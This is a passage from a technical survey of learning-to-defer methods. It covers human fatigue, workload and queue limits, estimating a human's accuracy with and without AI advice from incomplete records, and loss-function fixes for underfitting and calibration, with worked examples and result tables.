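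Fatigue caused by the work itself is harder to handle. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models the human's accuracy as a function of $\rho$, the number of cases already deferred in the session. Accuracy rises as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at about 100% after ten deferred cases, and falls to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

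When a person's accuracy depends on how many cases they have already taken, each deferral affects later ones, and choosing the action with the lowest expected error for each case separately no longer works. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time on the first case they take and 70% on the second, while the classifier would be wrong on 25% of cases like the first to arrive and 50% of cases like the second. The person is more likely to be right than the classifier on both, and deferring both gives an expected $0.10+0.30=0.40$ errors. If the classifier keeps the first case and defers only the second, the person is still on their first case, and the expected number of errors falls to $0.25+0.10=0.35$.

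The right comparison charges a deferral for the damage it does later. Let $F_{t+1}(\rho)$ be the lowest expected cost of all the cases after case $t$, when the human has already taken $\rho$. Deferring case $t$ really costs

$$\bar c_{\text{defer}}(x,\rho)+F_{t+1}(\rho+1)-F_{t+1}(\rho).$$

In the example, the added term is 0.20, so the loss from deferring the first case is 0.30 and the classifier should keep that case. The term can be negative early in a session, because an easy case helps the person warm up.

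Zhang and colleagues train a policy for this with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error over whole sessions. On four image datasets, the policy was more accurate than four methods that assume constant human accuracy, whatever share of cases the humans took. All the humans were simulated, and at a given workload they were equally likely to err on every image, whereas real fatigue may affect hard images more than easy ones.

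### A workload limit as a price

People who don't tire can still run out of hours. Suppose the human can take at most a fraction $\kappa$ of cases on average. Add a price $\lambda\ge0$ to every deferring action and let $\pi$ be the policy that picks the cheapest action at each input with the price included. If $\pi$ happens to defer exactly a fraction $\kappa$ of cases, no policy within the limit does better. To see why, take any other policy $\pi'$ that obeys the limit. Writing $d(\cdot)$ for the fraction of cases a policy defers,

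$$\mathbb E[c_{\pi'}]\;\ge\;\mathbb E[c_{\pi'}]+\lambda\big(d(\pi')-\kappa\big)\;\ge\;\mathbb E[c_{\pi}]+\lambda\big(d(\pi)-\kappa\big)=\mathbb E[c_\pi].$$

The first step holds because $d(\pi')\le\kappa$, and the second because $\pi$ has the lowest cost when the penalty $\lambda$ is included. The reduction therefore still works. The average weight of a deferring action becomes $C-\bar c_i(x)-\lambda$, the label weights don't change, and $C$ must be large enough to cover the penalty.

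The price depends on the demand from all the other cases. Suppose a team can take 300 of the 1,000 cases that arrive each day. Deferring with advice saves 0.05 on each of 200 cases like the running example and 0.15 on each of 100 harder ones, and the system does better alone on the rest. The team can take every case worth deferring, so the price is zero. If the number of harder cases rises to 300, they fill the team's capacity, and the price has to lie between 0.05 and 0.15. At a price of 0.10, the advised human's cost in the running example rises from 0.25 to 0.35. With $C=1.2$, the advised human's weight falls from 0.95 to 0.85, while label 1 stays at 0.90, so the system outputs label 1 even though neither those 200 cases nor the human's skill on them has changed.

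Zhang and colleagues adjust the penalty for deferring during training, so it doesn't need to be known in advance. The penalty rises when the policy defers more than an upper limit allows and falls again when the policy defers less. They also set a lower limit, with a second multiplier that rewards deferral when the human gets too few cases. This might suit an employer who wants staff to stay in practice.

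A fixed penalty for sending a case to an expert controls only the average number of cases sent. On a day with unusually many hard cases, the system will still send too many. To stay within a limit every day, the system has to raise the penalty as the remaining places run out.

### Queues and absences

The cost of deferring can change over time, for example when questions wait in a queue for an expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can answer questions itself or pass them to experts, who are always right but take time. Each waiting question adds a cost of $c_{\text{hold}}$ per round. The best policy defers when the expected cost of a wrong answer from the model exceeds the expert's fee plus the expected rise in future costs from lengthening the queue. It can therefore send a question to an expert when the queue is short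 but have the model answer the same question when the queue is long.

Their formula for the cost of clearing a queue gives a lower bound on this price. If the experts finish one case per round with probability $\mu$, and $b$ cases are already waiting, a new case adds at least

$$c_{\text{hold}}\Big(\frac{b+1}{\mu}-1\Big),$$

which is the cost of its own expected wait. Any cases deferred later will wait behind it, so the full price can be higher. With $c_{\text{hold}}=0.01$ and $\mu=0.5$, the bound is 0.01 for an empty queue and 0.07 with three cases waiting. The advised human in the running example leads label 1 by 0.05, so with three cases waiting the system should output label 1. Saketos and colleagues also tested the effect of ignoring the queue, on 50,000 medical exam questions. It did no harm when experts always finished before the next question arrived, but it was costly when they were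 slower.

Experts can also be absent. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) treat the list of experts on duty as part of the input, and leave absent experts out of both the training loss and the choice. With a fixed $C$, an expert's absence doesn't change the weights of the other actions. A well-trained system can then take the highest score among the experts who are present, as long as knowing who is on duty gives no further information about the case or about how well those experts are working. Night shifts could break that condition, since patients may be sicker and doctors more tired.

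Their method learns while in use and gets feedback only on the action it took, so it sometimes picks an available action at random. Under their assumptions, the average extra cost per case shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/3}$ after $T$ cases, so halving this bound takes eight times as many cases. To keep costs between 0 and 1, they scale down only the experts' costs, which causes the bias towards deferral noted earlier. With fees of 0.09, an advised human whose true cost is 0.31 would count as 0.284 and be chosen over a label that costs 0.30.

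## What if the data show the human's answer under only one condition?

The augmented loss needs a cost for every action on every record. The true label is enough to work out the cost of each label, but the cost of deferral depends on what the human would have answered both alone and after seeing the advice. With full observation, every record holds both answers. With limited observation, some answers are missing, and in ordinary practice a record holds only one, because the human either saw the advice or didn't. Software experts can easily supply every answer, but a person who has seen the advice can't then judge the case afresh.

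### Asking the same person twice

Medical researchers often have the same reader judge a case under each condition, leaving time between readings for the reader to forget it. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, experienced readers examined each CT scan of the colon three times, at least a month apart: without help, with the computer's marks visible from the start, and with the marks added after a first reading. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used a gap of 28 days and randomised which condition came first. Of its 68 participants, 17 missed the second session. If the people who drop out use advice differently from those who stay, the remaining records give the wrong error rate for the whole group.

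Repeated reading also takes a lot of expert time. Collab-CXR, a public collection of chest X-ray readings by 227 radiologists, includes both repeated and single readings. In one part, which *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses, each radiologist read the same 60 cases under four conditions, with and without an AI prediction and with and without the patient's history. In the largest part, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), each radiologist read 60 different cases, 15 per condition, so nobody read the same case both with and without AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) counts 33 radiologists in the part with repeated readings and 159 in the largest part. The single-reading design therefore covered nearly five times as many radiologists with only about 20% more readings (roughly 9,500 versus 7,900).

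A quicker method is to ask for an answer, show the advice and ask again, as Noti and Chen did with their crowdworkers. Asking twice records both outcomes in one sitting, but it may change them. A person who expects advice may take less care over the first answer, or may be reluctant to abandon an answer already given. The second answer also benefits from the person seeing the case again. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays without the computer and then again with it, and the analysis did not control for repeated exposure or reading order.

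The difference can affect the weights. Suppose the running example's accuracies, 72% alone and 84% with advice, came from asking twice, and that a second look without advice would have raised accuracy to 78%. If the effects of the second look and the advice add up, showing advice at the start also gives 78% accuracy, and deferring with it costs $0.22+0.09=0.31$ instead of 0.25. Label 1, at 0.30, is then the better choice. Answers collected this way suit a system that also asks first and advises afterwards, but that is a separate action from showing the advice at once, with its own error rate and probably a higher fee for the human's time.

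### Weighting the answers that exist

The alternative is to collect one answer per case and let chance decide under which condition. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the human sees the advice on a record, and let $I$ be 1 if they do and 0 if not. Inverse-probability weighting replaces the weight of deferring with advice by

$$\frac{I}{\rho}\,(C-c).$$

If a coin flip decides whether the human sees the advice, $\rho=1/2$. The weight for the advised human is $2\times1.01=2.02$ if they saw the advice and were right, $2\times0.01=0.02$ if they saw it and were wrong, and 0 if they didn't see it. The average is $\tfrac12(0.84\times2.02+0.16\times0.02)=0.85$, the same as with full observation. The weight for the unaided human uses $1-\rho$ in the same way, and the label weights need no correction. The loss is linear in the weights, so its expected value is also unchanged, and the earlier consistency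 results still apply. As with other incomplete records, $C$ has to be a fixed bound.

In the October version, Montreuil and colleagues set out the requirements for learning from such data. The designer must know the probability of assigning each condition, and every such probability must be above zero. These probabilities may depend on the input and on earlier records. Given the input and those records, the assignment must be independent of the current label and of what the advice would contain. When the expert is a person, the assignment must also be independent of how that person would have answered.

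Ordinary records often violate the last condition because people ask for advice when they need it. The human in the earlier example is sure on 60% of cases and, alone, is right on 90% of those and 45% of the rest. Suppose that advice raises the second figure to 75% and leaves the first unchanged, which gives the usual 84% overall. If the human looks at the advice only when unsure, the recorded error rate is 25% with advice and 10% without. After fees, the apparent costs are 0.34 and 0.15. A system trained on these records would always defer without advice, at a true cost of 0.33, even though deferring with advice costs 0.25.

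Dividing by the overall probability of seeing advice, 0.4, doesn't help, because the advised records still have an error rate of 25%. Recording the human's confidence would separate the two groups, but the data would still contain no advised answers for cases where the human is sure. We can get those answers only by changing how people get the advice, or by making an assumption about their behaviour.

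### Why the weighted estimate is noisy

Unbiased weights can still vary a great deal from sample to sample. Let $Z$ be 1 if the advised human errs, let $\bar c$ be the expected cost of deferring with advice, and let $\hat c$ be the estimate of that cost from $n$ records with the same input. Theorem 4 of the October version gives

$$n\operatorname{Var}(\hat c)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}{\rho}+\Big(\frac1\rho-1\Big)\big(C-\bar c\big)^2 .$$

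In the running example $\operatorname{Var}(Z)=0.16\times0.84\approx0.134$. With full observation $\rho=1$, the second term disappears and the scaled variance is 0.13. With $\rho=1/2$ and $C=1.1$, it is

$$\frac{0.134}{0.5}+(1.1-0.25)^2\approx0.27+0.72=0.99 .$$

Halving the number of advised answers has multiplied the variance by more than seven. The larger term, 0.72, comes from the coin, not from the human's errors. If only 45 of 100 records happen to get the advice, and the human errs on exactly the expected 16% of those, the average weight is $0.45\times2\times0.85=0.765$ and the estimated cost is 0.335. Label 1 then looks better. A fair coin gives 45 heads or fewer in 100 about 18% of the time. A larger constant raises the scaled variance much further, to about 95 when $C=10$.

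Dividing by the share of records that got the advice, instead of by $\rho$, removes the larger term. The estimate becomes the average cost on the advised records, with a scaled variance of about 0.27. Assigning advice to exactly half of the cases also removes that term for the sample as a whole, but the share that gets advice will still vary among similar inputs unless the designer balances it there too.

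### Using an answer that every record has

The October version's main method, reference conditional classification, reduces the noise further because every record holds the unaided answer of its reference expert. Take the human's own unaided answer as the reference, and suppose that a random half of 1,000 records also hold an advised answer. As in the earlier example of a discriminating human, the advice corrects a wrong answer on 15% of cases and spoils a right one on 3%. The steps are:

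1. Estimate the reference's error rate from all the records. The unaided human is wrong on 280 of the 1,000, so $\hat p=0.28$.
2. Among advised records where the reference was right, estimate how often the advised human errs. That is 15 out of 360, so $\hat a\approx0.04$.
3. Do the same where the reference was wrong. That is 65 out of 140, so $\hat b\approx0.46$.
4. Average the two rates: $0.72\times\frac{15}{360}+0.28\times\frac{65}{140}=0.16$.
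5. Add the fees of 0.09, which gives a cost of 0.25, and compare it with the costs of the other actions.

In use nobody knows whether the reference would be right on a new case, which is why step 4 averages over both possibilities.

The gain comes from step 1. Suppose that, by bad luck, the advised half contains 160 cases that the human got wrong alone instead of 140. The plain average over advised records would put the error rate at about 17.7%. The reference method knows from all 1,000 records that such cases make up 28% of the total, and still gives 16%. Writing $E$ for the reference's error, the scaled variance in large samples is

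$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[Z\mid E]\big)+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Z\mid E)\big].$$

Only the variation that the reference can't explain grows as advised answers become rarer. In the example, the explained part is 0.036 and the unexplained part is 0.098, so with $\rho=1/2$ the total is $0.036 + 0.098/\rho \approx 0.23$.

The table converts these variances into the approximate number of records needed to estimate the cost with a standard error of 0.025, which is half of the advised human's lead over label 1.

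| Data and estimate | Scaled variance | Records | Advised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on every record | 0.13 | 215 | 215 |
| Advice on half, inverse-probability weights | 0.99 | 1,590 | 790 |
| Advice on half, plain average of advised records | 0.27 | 430 | 215 |
| Advice on half, reference method | 0.23 | 370 | 185 |

Most of the improvement over inverse-probability weighting comes from removing the effect of the coin, which the plain average also does. Using the reference reduces the number of advised answers needed by about another 30. But it requires an unaided answer on all 370 records, so if the expert is a person, the problem of asking twice returns.

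Another reader or an existing classifier can be the reference instead. The human then has to answer each case only once, under a randomly chosen condition, and the unaided human becomes one more action with missing outcomes. But the reference helps only if its errors predict the human's. In the running example, a classifier would output label 1. If the advised human errs on 10% of cases with label 1 and 30% of cases with label 2, the scaled variance is 0.26, hardly lower than that of the plain average.

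The reference can also help even when every record is fully observed, if $a$ and $b$ are the same for every kind of case. Suppose 100 of 1,000 fully observed records have the input of interest, and the reference errs as often on those 100 as on the rest. Estimating $a$ and $b$ from all 1,000 cuts the variance of the estimated cost at that input by about two thirds. Estimating them from the 100 alone gives the plain average, so the variance does not fall. Pooling the records assumes that the human corrects and spoils answers at the same rates on every kind of case, and it biases the estimates if that is false.

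### Missing advice and losses other than 0-1

Each action's term in the training loss uses only the outcomes of that action and the reference. When some advice is missing, the method drops the terms that need it and divides the remaining advised terms by their probabilities of being present. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then the same as with full observation, under the conditions listed above. The earlier bound for this method therefore still holds, with an extra factor of $B$ if the task loss runs from 0 to $B$ instead of from 0 to 1. The bound depends on the surrogate excess over the whole population and doesn't give the number of records needed to make that excess small. Conditions that are rarely observed can also make training unstable because their terms get very large weights.

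The method can therefore handle losses such as the size of a forecasting error. Suppose errors can be at most 10 degrees, the reference is off by 3 degrees and the advised expert by 5. Dividing by 10 gives losses of 0.3 and 0.5. If one number is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and each forecast is called "wrong" when the number falls below its loss, then both are wrong with probability 0.3, only the advised one with probability 0.2, and neither with probability 0.5. Training uses these probabilities as fractional records, without drawing any numbers. The advised forecast is "wrong" with probability 0.5 overall, so averaging over the reference's two outcomes recovers the advised forecast's expected loss. Using the same number for both forecasts makes them disagree as rarely as possible, and forecasts with equal losses never disagree.

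### Tests with a fixed budget

If an organisation can afford a fixed number of pieces of advice for training, it can buy every piece for a few records or one piece for each of many. Montreuil and colleagues compared the two on FEVER and on Sensitive, a set of card payments in which three prediction models look for fraud and can pay for four increasingly detailed sets of customer and device data. Each source, once bought, served all three experts, and every expert's unaided answer was available on each training record. The weighted loss used the same complete records as the reference method with full observation. The figures are the average of prediction errors plus fees over eight runs:

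| Task | Pieces of advice bought | Reference method, all four on fewer records | Reference method, spread over more records | Weighted loss, all four on fewer records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 1,404 | 0.685 | 0.674 | 0.651 |
| FEVER | 11,248 | 0.627 | 0.601 | 0.624 |
| FEVER | 45,000 (all) | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.587 |
| Sensitive | 1,000 | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.285 |
| Sensitive | 8,000 | 0.263 | 0.256 | 0.270 |
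| Sensitive | 32,000 (all) | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.259 |

Spreading the advice gave a lower average cost at every budget except the largest on Sensitive, where the two methods had the same data. On FEVER, the gain was largest at the middle budgets, where it was 0.018 to 0.027 and appeared in all eight runs. The weighted loss did best at the two smallest FEVER budgets.

Part of the gain comes from extra labels. Spreading 8,000 pieces of advice over 8,000 payments uses four times as many labelled payments, and four times as many unaided answers, as putting all four pieces on 2,000. This comparison is fair when labels and unaided answers are easy to get, as with software experts, but not when each one takes a doctor's time. The budget also excludes the held-out records used to decide when to stop training. On FEVER, these records included all four pieces of advice for each of 3,750 claims, or 15,000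 pieces in total, more than ten times the smallest training budget. The weighted loss always had complete records, so these tests don't measure how it performs with inverse-probability weights.

A simulation fills that gap for a single input. The reference was wrong half the time, and the other action was wrong in 10% of cases where the reference was right and 90% of cases where it was wrong. With a one-in-four chance of observing that action, the scaled variance over 50,000 simulated datasets was 2.07 for inverse-probability weighting, 0.99 for the plain average and 0.52 for the reference method. The reference method's variance was 47.5% lower than the plain average's, close to the predicted 48%. But the simulated reference was unusually informative. For the running example, the formulas predict a reduction of only about 20% at the same one-in-four chance. When the simulated reference carried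 no information, the method had no advantage over the plain average, and with 512 records and a one-in-sixteen chance it did slightly worse.

### Choosing which answers to collect

Choosing the condition at random with fixed probabilities wastes answers on cases where the decision is already clear. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) focuses collection on the unclear cases. Its algorithm keeps a set of candidate routing rules and drops any whose estimated loss is clearly worse than the best. For each labelled record, it picks one expert at random, then queries that expert with a probability equal to the largest difference between the remaining candidates in the loss term for that expert, so it rarely queries when the candidates nearly agree. It divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the probability of getting that answer, which keeps the estimated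 loss unbiased.

Small query probabilities create large weights, but these are less harmful here because a record gets a small probability only when the candidates' losses on it are close together. Even after division by that probability, one answer can't change the comparison between two candidates by more than the number of experts.

The algorithm queries at most one expert per record. If each pair of expert and advice is treated as a separate expert, no person has to judge the same case twice. In tests on several datasets, DeSalvo and colleagues matched the accuracy of full querying with fewer than 40% of the queries. With three experts, the limit of one query per record already reduces the number of queries to at most a third of full querying.

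They also prove that in the best case the number of queries grows no faster than the square root of the number of records. That case requires a routing rule with almost no surrogate loss. With cross-entropy, this can't happen when two options are often both right, since the rule can't give both of them nearly all the probability. The discriminating human is right both with and without advice on 69% of cases, so the guarantee is of little use for choosing between those two options.

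### Filling in the missing answers

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, predict the missing answers instead. They train one network per human expert to imitate that person's answers, using expectation-maximisation. This procedure alternates between using the current networks to assign probabilities to the missing answers and retraining the networks and the deferral rule on the completed records. The same method could work for advice, with one network to imitate the human alone and another to imitate the human with advice.

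Nguyen and colleagues tested this by deleting answers at random and scoring each system by its accuracy, averaged over different workloads for the humans. On a set of tissue images with two human experts, the score was 89.5 with no answers missing, and 90.5, 90.0 and 88.4 with 30%, 50% and 70% missing. A simple method that chose only among the experts who had answered scored between 87.1 and 87.5 with missing answers. Small differences should be read with caution, because on another dataset, with eight experts, the score rose from 79.6 to 83.5 when 30% of the answers were missing. Nguyen and colleagues attributed this rise to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images.

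The procedure may also overestimate the accuracy of experts the model favours. The model treats the true label as coming from the chosen expert's answer, so when it favours an expert, it also assigns a higher probability to that expert's missing answers being right. Missing answers are also easier to handle when they are deleted at random. If people instead skip the cases they find hard, a network trained on the answers they gave will overestimate their accuracy on the cases they skipped.

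### Records that nobody randomised

Most organisations have years of past decisions but no experiment. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) use such records to train a deferral system where the decision is a choice of action, such as what interest rate to charge on a small loan. The records show only the result of the rate the human chose. These results measure the human's performance directly. To estimate how an algorithm would have performed, Gao and colleagues use inverse-probability weights, based on a classifier's estimate of how likely the human was to choose each action.

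The weighted estimate requires that every action had some chance of being chosen in every kind of case, and that nothing outside the record influenced both the choice and the result. If an airline's staff never offered some passengers double their fare, the estimate counts the reward of that offer as zero, whatever it would have been. For yes-or-no actions and rewards, Gao and colleagues suggest filling such gaps by assuming that the choice experts never make in some kind of case would have turned out badly. This is sensible when the experts' consistency reflects knowledge, but when it is only habit, the assumption wrongly treats it as evidence against the other choice.

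Hidden influences are harder to detect. Gao and Yin (2023) give a small example in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, adapted here to patients. Half the patients gain 2 from treatment A and nothing from B, and the other half gain 1 from B and nothing from A. The doctor can partly tell them apart using information that isn't in the record, and picks the right treatment 80% of the time. Patients gain 1.2 on average under the doctor, but would gain only 1.0 if everyone received A. However, 80% of the patients the doctor gave A were from the half that benefits from it, so the average recorded gain from A is 1.6. A system trained on these records would therefore replace the doctor with a rule that always gives A.

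To guard against this, Gao and Yin assume that the hidden information changes the odds of each choice by at most a factor $\Gamma$, and they use the worst result possible under that assumption. In the example, each treatment appears on half the records, so the usual weight is 2. With $\Gamma=4$, the true weight can lie anywhere between 1.25 and 5, and the worst case for always giving A is a gain of 1.0, so the system keeps the doctor. But we can't determine the right $\Gamma$ from the records. With $\Gamma=2$, the worst case is about 1.33, and the system wrongly replaces the doctor.

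Past records of advice have the same weakness, as in the example of the human who looks at advice only when unsure. A little randomisation avoids it. In the running example, withholding the advice on a random 5% of deferred cases would raise the average loss by only $0.05\times0.08=0.004$ per case, and would give the designer unaided answers collected with a known probability and for no hidden reason.

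## Why can a correct reduction still train badly?

Consistency describes what happens at the minimum of the loss. A real network learns from a limited number of records and stops short of that minimum. With some consistent losses, a small training error harms performance much more than with others. The system can then underfit, doing badly even on the data it was trained on. Fees and large numbers of labels or experts make this worse.

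### Targets that flatten

Suppose that, for some input, one label is right 90% of the time, ten experts are each right 80% of the time, and only errors count against the system. The system should output the label. In the weighted loss, the average weights are 0.9 for this label, 0.1 for all other labels together and 0.8 for each expert, which sum to 9. Cross-entropy training pushes the model's probability for each option towards that option's weight divided by 9.

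| | One expert | Ten experts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the average weights | 1.8 | 9 |
| Target for the best label | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Target for each expert | 0.44 | 0.089 |
| Gap | 0.056 | 0.011 |

With ten experts, a ten-percentage-point advantage in accuracy becomes a gap of about one percentage point between the targets. The targets are still in the right order, so the loss is still consistent.

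The smaller gap is only part of the problem, because the loss also grows with the number of experts. If nine other labels share the remaining 10% equally, the lowest possible average loss at this input is 1.8 with one expert and 22 with ten. An expert's score can equal the label's once the average loss is about 0.0029 above that minimum. This margin is the same for one expert or ten, because it depends only on the two weights, 0.9 and 0.8. With ten experts, the network has to fit a loss twelve times as large to within the same margin, and any of the ten scores can exceed the label's by chance. The surrogate excess $u$ therefore tends to grow as experts are added, so training can get worse even though the bound $2\sqrt{Cu}$ doesn't include their number.

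The reduction also weights records unequally. A record's total weight is 1 plus the number of experts who got it right, so with ten experts, a record they all get right has eleven times the weight of one they all get wrong. Yet a good classifier matters most on the records the experts get wrong.

*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using simulated experts on different dog breeds. Going from 4 experts to 20 raised the system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0% with the cross-entropy loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-vs-all loss. An ideal system could have ignored the extra experts. On Chaoyang, an image collection with answers from real people, the cross-entropy system's error rate rose from 1.3% with two experts to 3.4% with eight.

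Liu and colleagues attribute the poor training of both losses to flattened targets. That can't fully explain the problem for one-vs-all, whose targets are the accuracies themselves and don't shrink as experts are added. A more likely cause is that all its yes-or-no questions share one network, and twenty questions about the experts leave less of the network's capacity for the labels.

A fee flattens the targets even with a single expert. In 2022, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, traced this to the constant from which the reduction subtracts the costs. If the fee is $c_0$, the smallest safe fixed constant is $1+c_0$, and every label, right or wrong, then gets an extra weight of $c_0$ on every record. Ordinary classifiers sometimes use a little of this deliberately, under the name of label smoothing. Here the amount grows with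 the number of labels $n$. At an input where the expert is always wrong, the target for label $y$ is

$$\frac{\eta_y(x)+c_0}{1+n\,c_0}.$$

With 100 labels and a fee of 0.1, every gap between labels becomes eleven times smaller. Mozannar and Sontag subtract each cost from the largest cost on the same record, which removes the extra weight when the expert is right but not when the expert is wrong.

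Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and let it defer to a larger network. The small network's accuracy on its training data fell sharply as they raised the penalty for deferring.

### An expert who is right 122% of the time

A designer who wants to change a fee after training, or to tell users how reliable the expert is, needs an estimate of the expert's accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag's loss supplies one only indirectly. If the expert's accuracy at an input is $\alpha$ and errors are the only cost, the target for the deferral share is $q_\perp=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so the estimate is

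$$\hat\alpha=\frac{q_\perp}{1-q_\perp}.$$

The target never exceeds one half, because $\alpha$ is at most 1, but the network's softmax output can. For an expert who is right 90% of the time, the target is 0.474. If the network outputs 0.55, the estimated accuracy is 122%. Capping the estimate at 100% makes it a valid probability but still overstates the expert's accuracy.

With several experts, the denominator is 1 minus the sum of their shares. In the ten-expert case, that sum is 0.889. If the network overestimates each share by just 0.003, each expert's estimated accuracy rises from 80% to 113%. Verma and colleagues point out that a mistake about one expert also affects the estimates for the others, because they all use the same denominator.

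One-vs-all training avoids this, because each expert's estimate, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, depends only on that expert's score $s$ and always lies between 0 and 1. Verma and colleagues compared the one-vs-all and softmax losses on CIFAR-10 with 4 to 20 copies of one simulated expert. The calibration error, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy, was about 2% for one-vs-all and 4.5% for softmax. In another simulation, one expert always guessed while three others improved. The softmax system's calibration error for the guessing expert mostly rose as the others got better, but the one-vs-all system's did not.

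Better calibration didn't always lead to better decisions, since the softmax system was more accurate with 20 experts. One-vs-all also estimates each label's probability separately, so the probabilities need not sum to 1. Narasimhan and colleagues found that these estimates can be poor when there are many labels.

In 2023, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, showed that softmax itself isn't at fault. They prove that the invalid estimates arise whenever the underlying multiclass loss treats deferral as interchangeable with the labels. But deferral is different. Only one label can be right, while the expert can be right at the same time as the best label. Their asymmetric softmax therefore computes the label probabilities from the label scores alone. With $k^*$ for the top-scoring label, it estimates the expert's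 accuracy as

$$\frac{e^{s_\perp}}{e^{s_\perp}+\sum_{k\neq k^*}e^{s_k}} .$$

The denominator of the expert's estimated probability of being right leaves out the top label, so this estimate exceeds the top label's probability exactly when $s_\perp$ exceeds that label's score. The system can therefore still take the action with the highest score. If the exponentials of the scores are 7, 2 and 1 for three labels and 9 for deferral, the top label has probability $7/(7+2+1)=0.70$ and the expert's estimate is $9/(2+1+9)=0.75$, so the system defers. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy for the label plus a binary loss for whether the expert was right.

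Cao and colleagues tested the new softmax loss on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the rest. Its calibration error was 6.0%, compared with 11.1% for the 2020 softmax loss and 7.3% for one-vs-all. The new and old softmax systems had similar error rates (19.3% and 18.7%), but the new one deferred only 15% of cases, compared with 60% for the old one. On ImageNet-16H, which uses answers from real people, the new loss cut the calibration error from 22.9% to 8.1% and the error rate from 15.1% to 12.6%.

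The expert's estimate still contains the label scores, so training on the experts' answers also changes those scores. Later tests found that this does little harm with one expert but a lot with many.

### Adding the fee after training

Narasimhan and colleagues avoid the smoothing by keeping the fee out of the classifier's training. In their threshold correction, a network learns label probabilities $\hat\eta_y$ with ordinary cross-entropy and the expert's error rate $\hat\varepsilon$ with a yes-or-no loss. The system then defers when

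$$1-\max_y\hat\eta_y(x)\;\ge\;\hat\varepsilon(x)+c_0 .$$

Changing $c_0$ doesn't require retraining. The extra cost is at most $1+c_0$ times the average error in the label probabilities, summed over labels, plus twice the average error in $\hat\varepsilon$. Poor probability estimates therefore directly affect the decisions.

Their other method needs less accurate probabilities. It freezes the label scores after training without a fee, then trains one deferral score $r$ on

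$$c_{\text{mod}}\,\phi(r)+c_{\text{exp}}\,\phi(-r),\qquad \phi(t)=\log(1+e^{-t}),$$

where $c_{\text{mod}}$ is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's error plus the fee. At the minimum, $1/(1+e^{-r})$ equals the classifier's expected cost divided by the sum of the two expected costs. The system defers when this is above one half. In the running example, label 1 costs 0.30 and the advised human 0.25, so the value is $0.30/0.55\approx0.55$ and the case goes to the human. A new fee means retraining the deferral score, but not the labels.

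On artificial data, with a linear classifier that can't represent the label probabilities well, the trained deferral score did better than the threshold. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with an expert network that had seen only some of the classes, the threshold did slightly better. Both methods beat the cross-entropy and one-vs-all losses at most fees, especially at high fees, where the system should defer few cases. At those fees, the older losses did much worse than a plain classifier that never deferred.

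When human time gets more expensive, the classifier has to take over some of the experts' cases. Neither method lets a small classifier shift its capacity towards those cases. Any weakness in the classifier also carries over to the finished system.

### Giving the extra weight to one label

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, keep a single training run and change the loss instead. The extra weight on the labels is there to make them compare correctly with deferral, but only the best label needs to win that comparison. So one label can have the extra weight and the others can do without it. Nobody knows the best label in advance, and the loss uses the one that the model currently scores highest. With $\Phi_k$ for the smooth mismatch term of label $k$, and $m$ for the expert's answer, the loss on a record is

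$$\Phi_y+c_0\,\mathbf 1\{m\neq y\}\min_k\Phi_k+(1-c_0)\,\mathbf 1\{m=y\}\,\Phi_\perp .$$

The older loss sums over all labels where the new loss takes a minimum. With 100 labels, a fee of 0.4 and an input on which the expert guesses, the average weights sum to about 41 in the older loss and 1.4 in the new one.

The 2024 tests on CIFAR-100 used an expert who was right 94% of the time on half the classes and guessed on the others. These are errors plus fees per hundred cases:

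| Fee | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, corrected | One-vs-all | One-vs-all, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.18 | 20.56 | 24.69 | 22.86 |
| 0.2 | 25.37 | 22.37 | 31.45 | 23.60 |
| 0.3 | 31.65 | 23.76 | 42.66 | 23.99 |
| 0.4 | 35.32 | 24.41 | 50.65 | 25.20 |

At a fee of 0.4, both cross-entropy systems deferred 12% to 13% of cases, so their total fees were nearly the same and almost all of the 11-point difference between them came from wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels, the gain at that fee was about four points. Without data augmentation, the correction made no difference to cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 at the two lowest fees.

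The new loss isn't convex, because a minimum of convex functions generally isn't. It also gives extra weight to whichever label the model already favours, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. The consistency proof covers three base losses (cross-entropy, one-vs-all and the asymmetric softmax), but it concerns the overall minimum, which training may not reach.

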